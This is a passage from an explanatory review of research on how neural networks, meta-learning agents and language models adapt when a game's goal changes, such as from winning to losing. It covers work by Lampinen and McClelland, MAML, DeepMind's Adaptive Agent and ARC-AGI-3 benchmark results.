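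Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Return-to-Go Is More Than a Number*, still found large gaps between the total reward requested and the total achieved in several versions of the decision transformer. In HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, the requested total had almost no effect on the achieved total, although Chen and colleagues had found a nearly perfect match on this task.

Differences in training data may explain part of the disagreement. Chen and colleagues used data recorded from an agent while it was still learning to run. Tanaka and colleagues measured the standard network's error in HalfCheetah as 7.2 with data of that kind and 36.9 with data from a single mediocre policy. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because each scale covers the range of scores in its own data. Still, a network trained only on running at one level of skill has few examples of how to reach a different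 total.

Yang and Zhang got their network to follow requests much more closely by training a second network to estimate action values. They penalized the first network whenever a higher request led to an action with a lower estimated value, or a lower request to one with a higher value. Such a network can also meet some changed goals without retraining. When they changed only the requested total, their network did well on a task in which the cheetah had to run at a set speed.

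Better training can't remove every error, because some requests are impossible. *Hybrid Sequence Modeling and Reinforced Verification for Controllable Target-Conditioned Decision Making* (2025) points out that there may be no action that leads to the requested total from a given situation. For example, a player aiming for 300 points can face this problem at the door of the first igloo, because going in would push the score past 300.

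*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a different problem, caused by chance. Suppose one action always earns 50 points, while another earns 100 points a tenth of the time and otherwise nothing. Every 100-point result in the training data came from the second action, so a network given 100 points as its goal will choose that action and average only 10.

A single requested number doesn't express the extra condition "without going over." In *Learning Relative Return Policies With Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Ashley, Arulkumaran and colleagues trained agents on commands that state how the total reward should relate to a given number. The agents learned to follow these commands in two small tasks, including balancing a pole on a cart. In another approach, the user requests both a total reward and a total safety cost. *A Provable Approach for End-to-End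 Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that networks of this kind sometimes exceeded the cost limit and sometimes stayed needlessly far below it.

### Turning "win" into "lose"

In *Transforming task representations to perform novel tasks*, Lampinen and McClelland (2020) directly tested the switch from winning to losing in people and a neural network. They had helped write the 2017 commentary that urged training networks on many related tasks instead of building knowledge into them. Their network learns individual games and also learns how to get from one version of a game to another, which they call a meta-mapping.

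For the card games, the process has five steps:

1. The network sees examples from a game, each with a hand of cards, a bet and the resulting gain or loss. It turns them into a list of 512 numbers that represents the task, such as winning at poker.
2. Another part of the network uses this list to set the connection weights of a small "task network", which then chooses the bets.
3. The network receives pairs of lists from other games, such as the lists for winning and losing at blackjack. It turns these pairs into a list that represents the change from winning to losing.
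4. That list sets the task network's weights in the same way, but the task network now takes in the list for winning at poker and puts out a list for losing at poker.
5. The new list sets the weights once more, and the network plays to lose.

Steps 3 and 4 amount to a learned function F that acts on the representation of a task, z:

z(lose at poker) = F(z(win at poker))

During training, the program compares the output of F with the list the network has already formed for losing at that game and adjusts the network to bring the two closer. It never does this for poker, because the network has not been trained on losing at poker.

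A simpler method would be to add a fixed list of numbers for each kind of change, but Lampinen and McClelland prove that this can't work in general. They also trained the network on algebraic formulas, where the order of changes can matter. Adding 1 to x and then doubling gives 2x + 2, while doubling first and then adding 1 gives 2x + 1. Adding two lists of numbers gives the same result in either order, so the simpler method can't represent both.

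### People and the network in the card game

In the poker-like game, each player gets two cards, numbered 1 to 4 and colored red or black. The best hands have neighboring numbers in the same color. The player sees only their own hand and chooses one of three bets, one of which is zero. They win the amount they bet if their hand is better than the opponent's and lose it if their hand is worse.

Lampinen and McClelland recruited 40 people online. Nineteen passed a test of the rules, and 17 of them also showed that they understood the later instruction to lose. The paper's graph shows 19 people, but its supplement gives 17 as the number analyzed. Participants practiced on 32 hands and then played 24 more without seeing the results. The experimenters then told them that losing bets would now earn money and winning bets would cost money. They played another 24 hands, again without seeing the results,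 so they could not learn the new goal by trial and error.

The experiment used five card games, each in eight versions. Lampinen and McClelland trained the network on all but the four versions that involved losing at poker, so it had seen losing versions of only the other four games. They also trained a network without meta-mapping that received a short verbal description of each version. Scores are expected earnings as a percentage of what perfect betting would earn.

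| Player | Trying to win | Trying to lose at poker |
|---|---|---|
| People | 64% | 64% |
| Network with meta-mapping | Close to 100% | 85% |
| Network with descriptions only | Close to 100% | 2% |

People played far from perfectly, but on average they did no worse after switching goals. This is good evidence for Lake and colleagues' first conjecture in a very simple game. The sample is small, and people varied widely in how well they played and how much their play changed. The 95% confidence intervals are 57% to 70% for winning and 55% to 72% for losing, so a modest average drop or improvement is still possible.

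The network did better than people when the goal was to lose, although its score fell by about 15 points when it switched goals. It also trained for up to 100,000 rounds, while people played only 32 hands. The experiment therefore compares how well people and the network switch goals, but not how quickly they learn a game.

The card game also leaves out the hardest part of reversing a reward. Lampinen and McClelland (2019), in *Zero-shot task adaptation by homoiconic meta-mapping*, an earlier version of the work, say that to lose, the network must completely invert its action values. That is enough in the card game because each hand has a single bet, with no later decision. A program with accurate values could therefore lose perfectly by always choosing the lowest-valued bet. Choosing the lowest-valued action failed in the game with two decisions.

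### Swapping good and bad colors

Lampinen and McClelland's grid games are a better test because they require many moves in a row. The player moves around a six-by-six grid containing eight objects in two colors. In one game the player picks objects up, and in the other pushes them off the edge. Objects of the good color earn +1 and those of the bad color −1. A game ends after the player has picked up or pushed off four objects, or after 150 steps.

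The network took an image of the room as input and learned action values in much the same way as DQN. Lampinen and McClelland trained it on five pairs of colors, each with a good color and a bad one. For four of the pairs, they also trained it with good and bad swapped. For red and blue, they trained it only with red as the good color. They then made blue the good color and red the bad one, which reversed every reward.

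The table gives the network's reward as a percentage of the maximum. A player who kept collecting only red objects would score −100%.

| How the network got the new goal | Picking objects up | Pushing objects off |
|---|---|---|
| Meta-mapping, with tasks learned from examples | 88.0% | 71.7% |
| Meta-mapping, with tasks learned from descriptions | 69.2% | 74.9% |
| A description of the new task only | −92.8% | −79.7% |

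With meta-mapping, the network mostly chose the blue objects immediately, although it had never been rewarded for choosing them. Its results varied widely across five training runs, and the confidence interval for the 71.7% figure runs from 42.0% to 94.6%. Lampinen and McClelland also decided when to test the network on each of the two games by checking when it did best on the swapped version of the other game. The network didn't learn from that check, but a designer facing a truly new goal would have no such check to rely on.

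The network in the bottom row received a correct description of the new goal as input but still pursued red, so giving DQN a goal input would not be enough to make it flexible. Early in training, this network did slightly better than chance on the swapped games, but it became much worse at them as it mastered the games it practiced.

This network was small and had learned from 18 short descriptions such as "pick-up, red, blue, first", so its failure is weak evidence about language models trained on vast amounts of text. Descriptions alone worked as well as meta-mapping when the task was to recognize shapes and colors. Each new task in that experiment closely resembled one from training, whereas the swapped games contradicted what the network had learned.

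The learned swap also carried over to a different kind of object. Lampinen and McClelland trained the network to swap good and bad colors, then asked it to swap good and bad shapes, which it had never done. It earned 64% of the maximum with tasks learned from examples and 68% with tasks learned from descriptions. With descriptions alone it earned 18%, which was not clearly better than chance.

### Practice at changing goals

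The grid network, like the forward-backward method, is evidence against the conjecture that only planning with a model could explain such an easy switch. The network had no model of the results of its moves, and Lampinen and McClelland describe meta-mapping as a possible model-free alternative to planning.

The network could switch because it had practiced the same change in other games. People have had similar practice, so this is not necessarily an unfair advantage, but someone has to arrange the network's practice by telling it which tasks form a pair. To teach the network to finish each Frostbite level at the last possible moment this way, a designer would probably need other games in which it could learn both to hurry and to delay.

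A network trained on enough kinds of change may not need training on the exact kind it will face. In the algebra task, the network trained on 20 kinds of change, such as multiplying a formula by 3. It scored 89.0% when it applied these to new formulas and 85.5% when it applied kinds of change it had not trained on. Lampinen and McClelland did not try this in the card or grid games, where the network had trained on at most three kinds of change.

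In *Flexibility in Neural Network Models*, an essay from about the same time, Lampinen blames the inflexibility of game-playing networks on overly simple training rather than on neural networks themselves. Lampinen concedes that none of the methods discussed had reached fully human flexibility. Frostbite would be a much harder test than a room of six by six squares.

Switching back should be easy for a network like this, because a new goal changes only the list of numbers that represents the task. If the first attempt at a new goal is poor, further training can improve that list without changing the rest of the network. In the algebra task, training that started from the list meta-mapping produced had about an eighth as much total error as training from the next best starting point, and the network kept its earlier skills.

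## Meta-learning across many goals

Networks trained on many goals can learn to switch between them after a few games, or even a few moves. They infer which goal applies from the rewards they receive, without being told. They are much less reliable when the new goal is unlike the ones they were trained on.

In meta-learning, a system trains on many tasks so that it needs little experience to learn another. *A Survey of Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Beck, Vuorio and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual aim as a policy that can adapt to any new task from a given distribution with as little data as possible. The new tasks therefore normally come from the same range as the training tasks. In Lake and colleagues' thought experiment, by contrast, the player is told the new goal but may never have tried anything like it.

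### Networks that learn in memory

Two groups published nearly the same design in November 2016: Duan, Schulman and colleagues (2016), in *RL²*, and Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2016), in *Learning to reinforcement learn*. Wang and colleagues, who worked at DeepMind, cited Lake and colleagues' critique as a direct challenge that they hoped to meet. Both groups used a recurrent network, whose activity at one step feeds into the next and so serves as a memory. Training works like this:

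1. The program picks a task at random and clears the network's memory.
2. The network plays the task for a while. At each step it receives the current situation, its own last action and the reward that followed. In Duan and colleagues' version, its memory carries over from one game to the next.
3. The program picks another task, clears the memory and starts again.
4. Meanwhile, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm slowly adjusts the network's weights to increase the total reward over the whole time it spends on a task.

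Because the total counts reward over the network's whole time on a task, the network can gain by using its first moves to find out which actions bring reward. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the network holds what it learns about a new task in its memory. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the network's inputs, the network did no better than chance on simple gambling tasks.

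Suppose such a network had trained on the earlier two-decision game with both normal and reversed rewards. In its first game, it could jump and choose x. A reward of −10 would show that the rewards were reversed, and the network would jump and choose y from the second game on.

Duan and colleagues tested their network on slot machines with unknown chances of paying. With 10 machines and 100 pulls, it won 83.5 times on average, compared with 82.8 for the best hand-designed method and 49.9 for random choices. With 50 machines and 500 pulls, it won 438.9 times, compared with 463.7 for the best hand-designed method.

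Wang and colleagues gave their network a harder test based on an old experiment with monkeys. The network saw two unfamiliar pictures, one worth +1 and the other −1, and had to choose between them up to ten times as they changed sides at random. Successful networks always picked the rewarded picture from the second choice on, but only 43% of training runs reached this level, even with the best design and settings.

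Wang and colleagues also used a version of the two-step gambling game that Daw and colleagues had given to people. One of the two final screens paid 90% of the time and the other 10%, and the program decided at random which was which at the start of each episode. Nothing else changed, so each episode in effect set one of two goals in a familiar game. After a win on the screen that its first choice rarely led to, the network tended to switch that choice, as a planner would, although the algorithm that trained it was model-free. Wang and colleagues caution that the pattern has other possible explanations, but it suggests that a network can learn to behave like a planner without having one built in.

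### Starting weights that need only a small change

Finn, Abbeel and Levine (2017), in *Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning for Fast Adaptation of Deep Networks*, kept ordinary learning by adjusting weights but looked for better weights to start from. Their method, MAML, searches for starting weights θ from which one small update gives good results on any of the training tasks. For task i, the update is:

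θ′ᵢ = θ − α × ∇Lᵢ(θ)

Here Lᵢ is the loss on the task, which in reinforcement learning is minus the expected total reward. The gradient ∇Lᵢ is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and α is the size of the step. MAML then chooses θ to make the losses after the update as small as possible:

minimize over θ: Σ Lᵢ(θ′ᵢ) = Σ Lᵢ(θ − α × ∇Lᵢ(θ))

Ordinary training on all the tasks would minimize Σ Lᵢ(θ), the sum of the losses before any update. The difference from MAML is especially large when the reward is reversed. A policy's expected total reward changes sign with the reward, so the losses for the normal and reversed goals add up to zero for any weights, and ordinary training on an equal mix of the two cannot reduce that sum. MAML can still learn from this mix. The gradients for the two goals point in exactly opposite directions, so MAML needs a starting point from which a step one way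 produces good play for one goal and an equal step the other way produces good play for its opposite.

### Running forwards or backwards

Finn and colleagues tested this on a simulated cheetah and a simulated four-legged "ant". The reward was the robot's speed either forwards or backwards, depending on the task, so switching tasks reversed the reward. The input did not indicate which direction was rewarded. Each update of the cheetah's weights used 20 new episodes of 200 steps. The table gives the average total reward per episode for MAML and a variant that kept the weights fixed and adjusted only a few extra input numbers.

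| Updates | Episodes of practice | MAML | Extra inputs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −51 | −40 |
| 1 | 20 | 293 | −44 |
| 2 | 40 | 313 | −38 |
| 3 | 60 | 316 | −43 |

Nearly all the improvement came from the first update, after 4,000 steps of practice. By comparison, the cheetah in *Reward Inflation*, which had trained only to run forwards, was still recovering over the first 200,000 steps after its reward changed. The ant needed 40 episodes per update. Both robots adapted much faster with MAML than from random weights or from a network trained on all the tasks in the ordinary way. Ordinary training was sometimes worse than starting from random weights, perhaps because opposite goals cancel out.

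The cheetah's average may obscure a difference between running forwards and backwards. *The effects of negative adaptation in Model-Agnostic Meta-Learning* (2018) found that the cheetah's starting policy was already much better at running backwards, and that the update improved its backward running very little, so most of the gain was in running forwards. The ant had no such bias and improved equally in both directions. When the goal was a particular speed, the update made both robots worse at some speeds that the starting policy had already handled well.

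A later method called PEARL adapts without changing the policy's weights. A separate network turns recent experience into a short list of numbers, which the policy takes as an input. *Efficient Off-Policy Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2019) tested it on forward and backward running, among other tasks, and measured its performance after two episodes. In *Adaptation of Quadruped Robot Locomotion with Meta-Learning* (2021), PEARL needed at least three episodes, or 480 steps, to reach near-perfect performance with a simulated four-legged robot, while MAML needed about 20 episodes. After three episodes, PEARL's numbers for walking forwards were distinguishable from those for walking backwards, so it had in effect identified which task it was doing.

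### Recognizing a goal is easier than understanding one

Recognizing one of two known goals takes very little evidence. Suppose the two are equally likely at first and each reward signal points to the right one 90% of the time. Wang and colleagues' easiest slot machines work this way, since one pays 90% of the time and the other 10%. Each signal multiplies the odds by 9:

| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
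|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| One signal | 9 to 1 | 90% |
| Two signals that agree | 81 to 1 | 98.8% |

A player who learned to pursue both goals during training can therefore switch after one or two rewards. The rewards only select between two known ways of playing, so the player doesn't need to understand a new goal. *Context Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2021) calls the forwards-or-backwards test simplistic for a similar reason: it contains only two unique tasks.

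In Frostbite, an agent trained on both the normal and reversed rewards could land on one white floe and see whether its reward was +10 or −10. If it was −10, the agent could return to the shore and stand still. It would finish with a game score of 10 instead of zero, because it had to score once to find out that scoring was bad. A person who has heard the goal doesn't need this test. But if only fish counted, landing on a floe would bring no reward, and the agent would not have practiced a way of playing that fits that result.

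*AdaRL* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) builds this kind of recognition into the agent's design. The agent learns a model that all versions of a game share and a few numbers that describe how the versions differ. In a new version, it estimates those numbers from a few samples and applies the policy it already has, with no further training. Huang and colleagues prove that a change only in how things look, such as a new color, doesn't alter the best policy as a function of the underlying situation. A change in the reward can alter it, so the policy needs information about that change as an input. The method should work well if the new goal differs from the old ones in ways the agent's numbers already capture, and poorly otherwise.

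An agent also takes longer to recognize a goal that changes without warning during play. In the example above, each signal for the new goal cancels one for the old goal, so an agent that assumed the goal was fixed and had seen ten signals for the old one would need ten for the new one just to return to even odds. The old evidence in its memory would slow its adaptation much as old rewards in a replay memory slow a DQN's.

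Wang and colleagues showed that training can reduce this problem. They trained a network on pairs of slot machines whose chances of paying changed during an episode, quickly in some episodes and slowly in others. The network learned to expect reversals and gave more weight to recent results when the changes were fast. It did better than standard methods with a fixed learning rate.

### DeepMind's Adaptive Agent

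DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team (2023) tested meta-learning on a far wider range of tasks in *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space*. The team trained its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, in XLand, a simulated three-dimensional world of cubes, spheres and pyramids. A typical goal is to hold a black cube, and the agent earns a reward for every moment that the goal is met. If there is no black cube at first, the agent has to make one by bringing certain objects together, and the rules for what each combination produces are often hidden. Other combinations destroy objects the agent needs and can make the task impossible.

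Each attempt lasts 10 to 40 seconds. The world then resets, but the agent keeps its memory and can use what it learned in earlier attempts. AdA's memory is a transformer that can use the previous 1,800 steps, or about four minutes. A plain recurrent network couldn't adapt in this world.

XLand allows more than 10⁴⁰ tasks, and the team drew 25 billion of them for training by combining 50,000 landscapes with 500,000 games. A program selected tasks that were neither too easy nor too hard for the agent at each stage. The goals were much less varied. Each goal is a relation between two objects, such as being close together, that either must hold or must not hold. By a rough count, this allows on the order of a thousand goals, and most of the variety comes from the landscapes, objects and rules.

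AdA's score rose with more attempts on over 80% of 1,000 unseen tasks of the same general kind. The team also designed 30 tasks by hand and compared AdA with 100 people, who first completed 23 practice tasks. Each person had between one and eight attempts at a task, and eight attempts take at most about five minutes. Both AdA and the people improved with more attempts, and on most tasks AdA's scores rose at least as steeply as the people's. In one task with hidden rules, AdA's score on the eighth attempt was close to that of a version that had trained on the hand-designed tasks. The people reported a lag in the controls, which may have lowered their scores.

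AdA couldn't solve a few tasks that people could. In one, the player has to bring two objects together, but touching or lifting either one destroys it. The solution is to push them with a third object. Tool use of this kind is extremely rare in XLand, and AdA still failed after the team showed it a successful human attempt. Demonstrations helped with several other tasks, but human demonstrations never enabled AdA to solve a task it couldn't already solve. People failed at a task that AdA could do, which required handling eight objects on a high platform without knocking them off.

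These results are mainly about learning a new game quickly. AdA receives its goal as an input and usually has to discover how the world works. The goal also stays the same across all attempts at a task, so the experiment doesn't show how well AdA would switch goals in a world it had just explored.

Two of the hand-designed tasks come close to testing this. They share a landscape, but the goal is a yellow cube on the right in one and a black cube on the left in the other. AdA did worse at first when the goal was the yellow cube, and tended to go to the black one instead. The team suspects that training had left it with a preference for black cubes or for objects on the left. A demonstration corrected the mistake. Even after training on billions of tasks, then, the agent sometimes pursued a different goal from the one in its input.

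### Goals outside the training range

More recent research is often called in-context reinforcement learning. In the usual version, a transformer reads a record of recent play and adapts to it while its weights stay fixed. One way to train it is to have it continue recordings of another program learning a task, so that it learns how play improves. Another is to give it a record of play, good or bad, and train it to predict the best action.

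In theory, a transformer trained in the second way on unlimited data should weigh evidence exactly as in the 90% example. Chen, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, checked whether trained transformers do this on slot machines and similar tasks. They tested whether the transformer's choices stayed the same when the same evidence was rearranged, as they should. They also tested whether its choice probabilities stayed the same on average as it added its own predictions of what would happen next to the evidence.

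The 90% example shows why the probability should stay the same on average. After one signal, the next has an 82% chance of agreeing, which would raise the probability to 98.8%, and an 18% chance of disagreeing, which would lower it to 50%. The weighted average is 90%, the same as before the second signal. The transformers consistently failed both tests, even when they performed nearly as well as a standard method that weighs the evidence exactly. They had learned a good approximation for the tasks they were trained on, so there is less reason to trust them on unfamiliar ones.

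Wang and colleagues had already found mixed results on unfamiliar slot machines. Networks trained on pairs in which one machine's chance of paying determined the other's did worse when the two chances were unrelated. But networks trained on easy pairs, where one machine was much better, also did well when the difference was small. A network could therefore handle a harder version of a familiar problem more easily than a problem with a different structure.

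*Scalable In-Context Q-Learning* (2025) trained agents controlling the simulated cheetah and ant on the lower part of a range of target speeds or directions, then tested them on the rest. Its method consistently outperformed the methods it was compared with. The paper attributes this to the method's learned model of the world, because the way a body moves stays the same whatever the target. This supports Lake and colleagues' view that a model helps when goals change, although running faster is only a small change from running more slowly.

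Running backwards after practicing only forward speeds is closer to what Lake and colleagues had in mind. *Adaptive Policy Backbone via Shared Network* (2025) trains the cheetah on forward speeds from 0 to 3, then gives it a target speed of −2. The method adjusts its weights during the test, so this is a test of faster retraining. A transformer with fixed weights would face a harder challenge. A person told to run backwards needs no episodes of experience first, but in-context methods usually need many to generalize to a new task, as *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* notes.

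### What fast adaptation costs

MAML's cheetah adapted in 4,000 steps, but only after up to 80 million steps of training (500 rounds of 40 tasks, with 20 episodes of 200 steps per task), not counting the episodes that test each update. If ordinary retraining takes about 200,000 steps, as *Reward Inflation* roughly suggests, 80 million steps would be enough to retrain for 400 changes of direction. The comparison is loose because the two experiments used different learning algorithms. Still, for only two goals, training a separate policy for each and switching between them would take fewer steps.

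PEARL needs far fewer training steps. *Model-based Adversarial Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2020) used 2.5 million steps to train it on a different set of tasks, compared with 80 million for MAML. With 2.5 million steps of training, meta-learning would save as many steps as it used after about a dozen changes of goal.

AdA trained for 100 billion steps, which took four weeks on 64 of Google's specialized chips, after a week of training a smaller network to guide it. If each step is one decision, at 7.5 decisions per second, this is over 400 years of play, about 4,000 times DQN's 924 hours on a single Atari game. People also adapt quickly because of long earlier experience, as the reviewer of the 2016 paper pointed out, so a fair comparison has to count their experience as well as AdA's training. A 30-year-old has been awake for roughly 20 years. AdA needed about twenty times as much experience,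 all of it in one kind of simulated world, though it had to learn to see and move from scratch.

People's experience also prepares them for a much wider range of goals than AdA's does. AdA receives each goal as six numbers, which specify a relation, whether it should hold, and the shapes and colors of two objects. These numbers cannot express "get as close as possible to 300 points without going over", which a person can understand from the sentence alone.

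## Language models in unfamiliar games

A language model takes ordinary sentences as input, so it can be told any of the Frostbite goals, as a person can. In 2026 the best language models learned unfamiliar turn-based games in fewer moves than a typical person. But there seems to be no published experiment in which a model masters a game for one goal and then has to play it for another.

### How a language model differs from DQN

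A language model first learns to predict text from an enormous amount of writing, then trains further on following instructions and reasoning. Its training text covers mazes, keys, enemies and people who lose on purpose, so it has information about these before it plays a new game, whereas a DQN starts its first game with random weights.

The model's weights normally stay fixed while it plays, so what it learns about the game is stored in its context, the text it works from at each move. This can include earlier screens, its own moves and its notes. A new goal is added to the context as one more sentence. The model has no table of old action values to correct, but its notes may contain plans for the old goal, which could mislead it much as old rewards in a replay memory mislead a DQN.

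### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of 135 small games that tests how efficiently a player can work out something unfamiliar. In the format described in *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), the player sees a grid of 64 by 64 colored squares and can use at most five control keys, press an undo button and click on a square. Nothing happens until the player acts. The games contain no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures, so players can't rely on knowledge such as that a key opens a door. Each game has at least six levels, starting with an easy one, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones.

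The instructions tell the model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but it has to discover what counts as winning. Lake and colleagues' player, by contrast, already knows the game and is told the goal.

The score for each level compares the model's actions with a human baseline:

level score = (baseline number of actions / model's number of actions)²

A model that takes 100 actions where the baseline is 10 scores 1%. If it takes more than five times the baseline, the test stops. Models get a little extra credit for beating the baseline, which can make up for slower levels. Later levels count for more. Only actions in the game count, so a model can reason or run programs for any length of time between moves. The score therefore measures how much experience of the game a player needs, not how much computation it uses.

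ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the baseline comes from 458 members of the public who played in 90-minute sessions in San Francisco and saw each game only once. For each level, the baseline is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. This is a higher standard than it sounds because it excludes people who got stuck. On the 25 public games, people finished the game in only 145 of 342 attempts. OpenAI (2026) estimates in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* that the average human tester would have scored 48%.

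### From below 1% to 100%

In March 2026 the best models could hardly play these games. By November three companies had models that scored above 97%.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6, the best model at the test's release | 0.50% |
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 | 7.78% |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra, standard set-up | 62.7% |
| September 2 | GPT-6 Astra, with its reasoning kept between moves | 99.9% |
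| November 9 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 97.72% |
| November 10 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 99.09% |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100.00% |

The July and November scores come from ARC Prize's *Results*, and the two September scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In a maximum-effort run with its reasoning kept, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Some smaller models still scored far lower, such as Inkling 2 Small, which scored 2.55% in November.

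Newer results come from systems that run offline on limited hardware. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with 72.56%, in results released on December 4. ARC Prize reported that the team had won a milestone prize in June with a small open model that played by writing and running Python programs. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard using one graphics processor for nine hours. Its agents never trained their weights on the test games. They tested ideas in short bursts of action and saved confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs in files.

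### Why memory made such a difference

The standard set-up carries forward only the notes a model writes and discards its private reasoning behind each move. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's poor results, it found that the model was working out the game again at every turn. The oldest moves also dropped out of its context as the record grew. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarized old material instead of deleting it, which raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3% and cut the model's text output to a sixth.

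OpenAI has an interest in the higher figure, but ARC Prize found a similar effect with GPT-6 Astra. In the standard set-up, Astra scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on how much reasoning effort it used. When its reasoning was kept, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% across all effort levels. A large effect makes sense because Astra's weights don't change as it plays, so deleting its reasoning deletes much of what it has learned. Keeping the reasoning is also closer to the conditions for people, who could remember what they had been thinking. ARC Prize still reports both scores because it believes a future general AI should manage with the standard set-up.

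Practice on similar games may also have contributed to the rise. *ARC-AGI-3* warns that developers could generate large numbers of look-alike games and train on them. The foundation designed the private games to differ from the public ones so that such training would help less, but it can't rule it out.

### Notes and programs

GPT-6 Astra took notes on games in a compact shorthand. One note gave the turn number, the player's position, whether the player was carrying anything and which way it faced. Others listed where to click, and in what order, to lengthen or rotate part of a mechanism. When ARC Prize also let Astra run code, it wrote a set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it first wrote a route-finding program, then added programs for combat and moving patrols, and another that checked its predictions against what happened.

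Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Schema*, built a system around programs like these. It works in four steps:

1. The language model writes a program that predicts the next screen from the current screen and the chosen action.
2. The system runs all past moves through the program and lists its wrong predictions, so that the model can correct it.
3. The model chooses a target, and a search procedure uses the program to look for a sequence of actions that reaches it.
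4. The system carries out the plan one action at a time and stops as soon as a prediction turns out wrong.

EMPA, the earlier rule-learning planner, could express only certain kinds of rules, whereas a model using Schema can write any program. On the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games, Claude Fable 5 scored 58.7% in Claude Code, a programming tool that already let it keep notes and run code, and 99.2% with Schema. With Schema, it finished all 183 levels in 57% of the human baseline's total actions.

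Zeng and colleagues then removed parts of the system and tested it on the ten public games with the largest human action counts, using Claude Opus 4.8:

| Version of Schema | Score |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9% |
| Rules written in prose instead of a program | 58.8% |
| No tools for checking the program against past moves | 62.3% |
| No planning tools | 59.2% |
| No checks while carrying out a plan | 52.4% |

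One level shows why planning mattered. The player had to change a symbol's appearance and deliver it before running out of energy. The version without planning tools started the level with a program that had correctly predicted all 252 earlier moves, but it worked out its route by hand and took 233 actions, compared with 65 for the complete system. Knowing how the game worked was not enough to play it efficiently, as the experiments with EMPA had also shown.

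Results on the public games need some caution, because these games are easier than the private ones and anyone designing a system can study them. The gains can also be uneven. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that a set-up from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one public game but left it at 0% on another.

Schema's third step is close to what Lake and colleagues thought people do when a goal changes. The agent can use the same program to plan for successive targets, such as testing an unfamiliar object, then reaching a certain spot, then finishing the level. In principle, a user could add "finish with the lowest possible score" as another target if the program tracks the score. Zeng and colleagues did not try goals of this kind.

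A program can pass every check and still lack a rule that matters. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) adds a rule to a small board game: if both generals survive 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins. This rule decided about 2.5% of games between random players, but about half of games between competent ones. A program tested on random games could omit the rule and still look nearly perfect. A change of goal could expose the same weakness in, for example, a Frostbite program tested only on high-scoring games.

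### How people learn the same games

In *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds*, Liu, Warrier and colleagues (2026) asked people to talk continuously while they played the public ARC-AGI-3 games. The researchers compared 144 successful games by 64 people with 119 successful games by language models using Schema or one of two similar systems.

People often used rough rules. One player noticed that an enemy followed behind and led it on a detour without working out how far behind it stayed. Such descriptions appeared in 50% of the human games and 14.3% of the models' games. The models more often recorded exact distances and positions, such as a downward movement of six pixels.

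People also explored more without a particular idea in mind. Such exploration made up 40.6% of their information-gathering actions, compared with 10.7% of the models', although another 35.5% of the models' information-gathering actions mixed several kinds of investigation. Both groups spent about 49% of these actions testing a specific idea. After learning all the main rules of a level, people took another 95 actions on average to finish it, while the models took 49. Part of the models' advantage therefore seems to come from using the rules well after discovering them.

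The method may partly explain these differences. Liu and colleagues told people that detailed commentary mattered more than speed, but people don't say everything they think. The models left code and written notes, where exact rules are easier to find. The comparison also leaves out everyone who failed.

Still, the results suggest how people and models might differ after a change of goal. A player can escape an enemy with a rough idea of how it moves, but needs to know the exact delay to let it come as close as possible. A model that has already recorded the delay would have less left to learn. But people who explore without a plan may come across things that become useful only once the goal changes.

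### Telling a model the rules

In *DiG-bench*, Battleday, Sandbrink and colleagues, including Tenenbaum (2026), tested models on 70 games made of short strings of text. Players have to discover both the rules and how to win. In one game, for example, lilies grow only on the graves of roses. Many games include a separate practice area for experiments, and players are not penalized for taking extra steps within the limit.

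Claude Opus 5 did best in the original tests, winning 50 of the 70 games. At least one person won each game on a first attempt, but this doesn't show how an average person would do. Battleday and colleagues recruited players partly from puzzle-solving communities, and some games took people more than an hour. On levels that both people and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed, people averaged 49 steps and Gemini averaged 46.

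GPT-6 Astra came out after these tests. Zeng and colleagues found that at maximum effort it won 19 of the 21 public DiG-bench games without Schema and all 21 with it. This is some evidence that Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score reflects more than practice with colored grids. But high scores on ARC-AGI-3 don't always carry over to DiG-bench. Prime Agent, a system that runs Opus 5, had scored 95.5% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, but it did no better than Opus 5 alone on the hardest DiG-bench games.

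Battleday and colleagues also gave Gemini 3.1 Pro a short description of each game's rules and how to win, with no advice on strategy. It won 69 of the 70 games, compared with 18 when it had to work out the rules and the goal itself. Having this information put Gemini close to the position of Lake and colleagues' player, but it had never played these games for a different goal, so it had no old plans or habits to set aside.

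In turn-based games like these, the best models now need less play to learn a game than most people do. Like the earlier comparisons with DQN, this one counts only play in the game itself, so it leaves out the models' training on more text than anyone could read in a lifetime.

### Playing to lose or for an exact score

The published work closest to a reversed goal seems to be a set of games in *From Belief Entrenchment to Robust Reasoning in LLM Agents* (2025). The set includes versions of Nim, in which players take turns removing items. Whoever takes the last item wins in the normal version but loses in the reversed version, known as misère.

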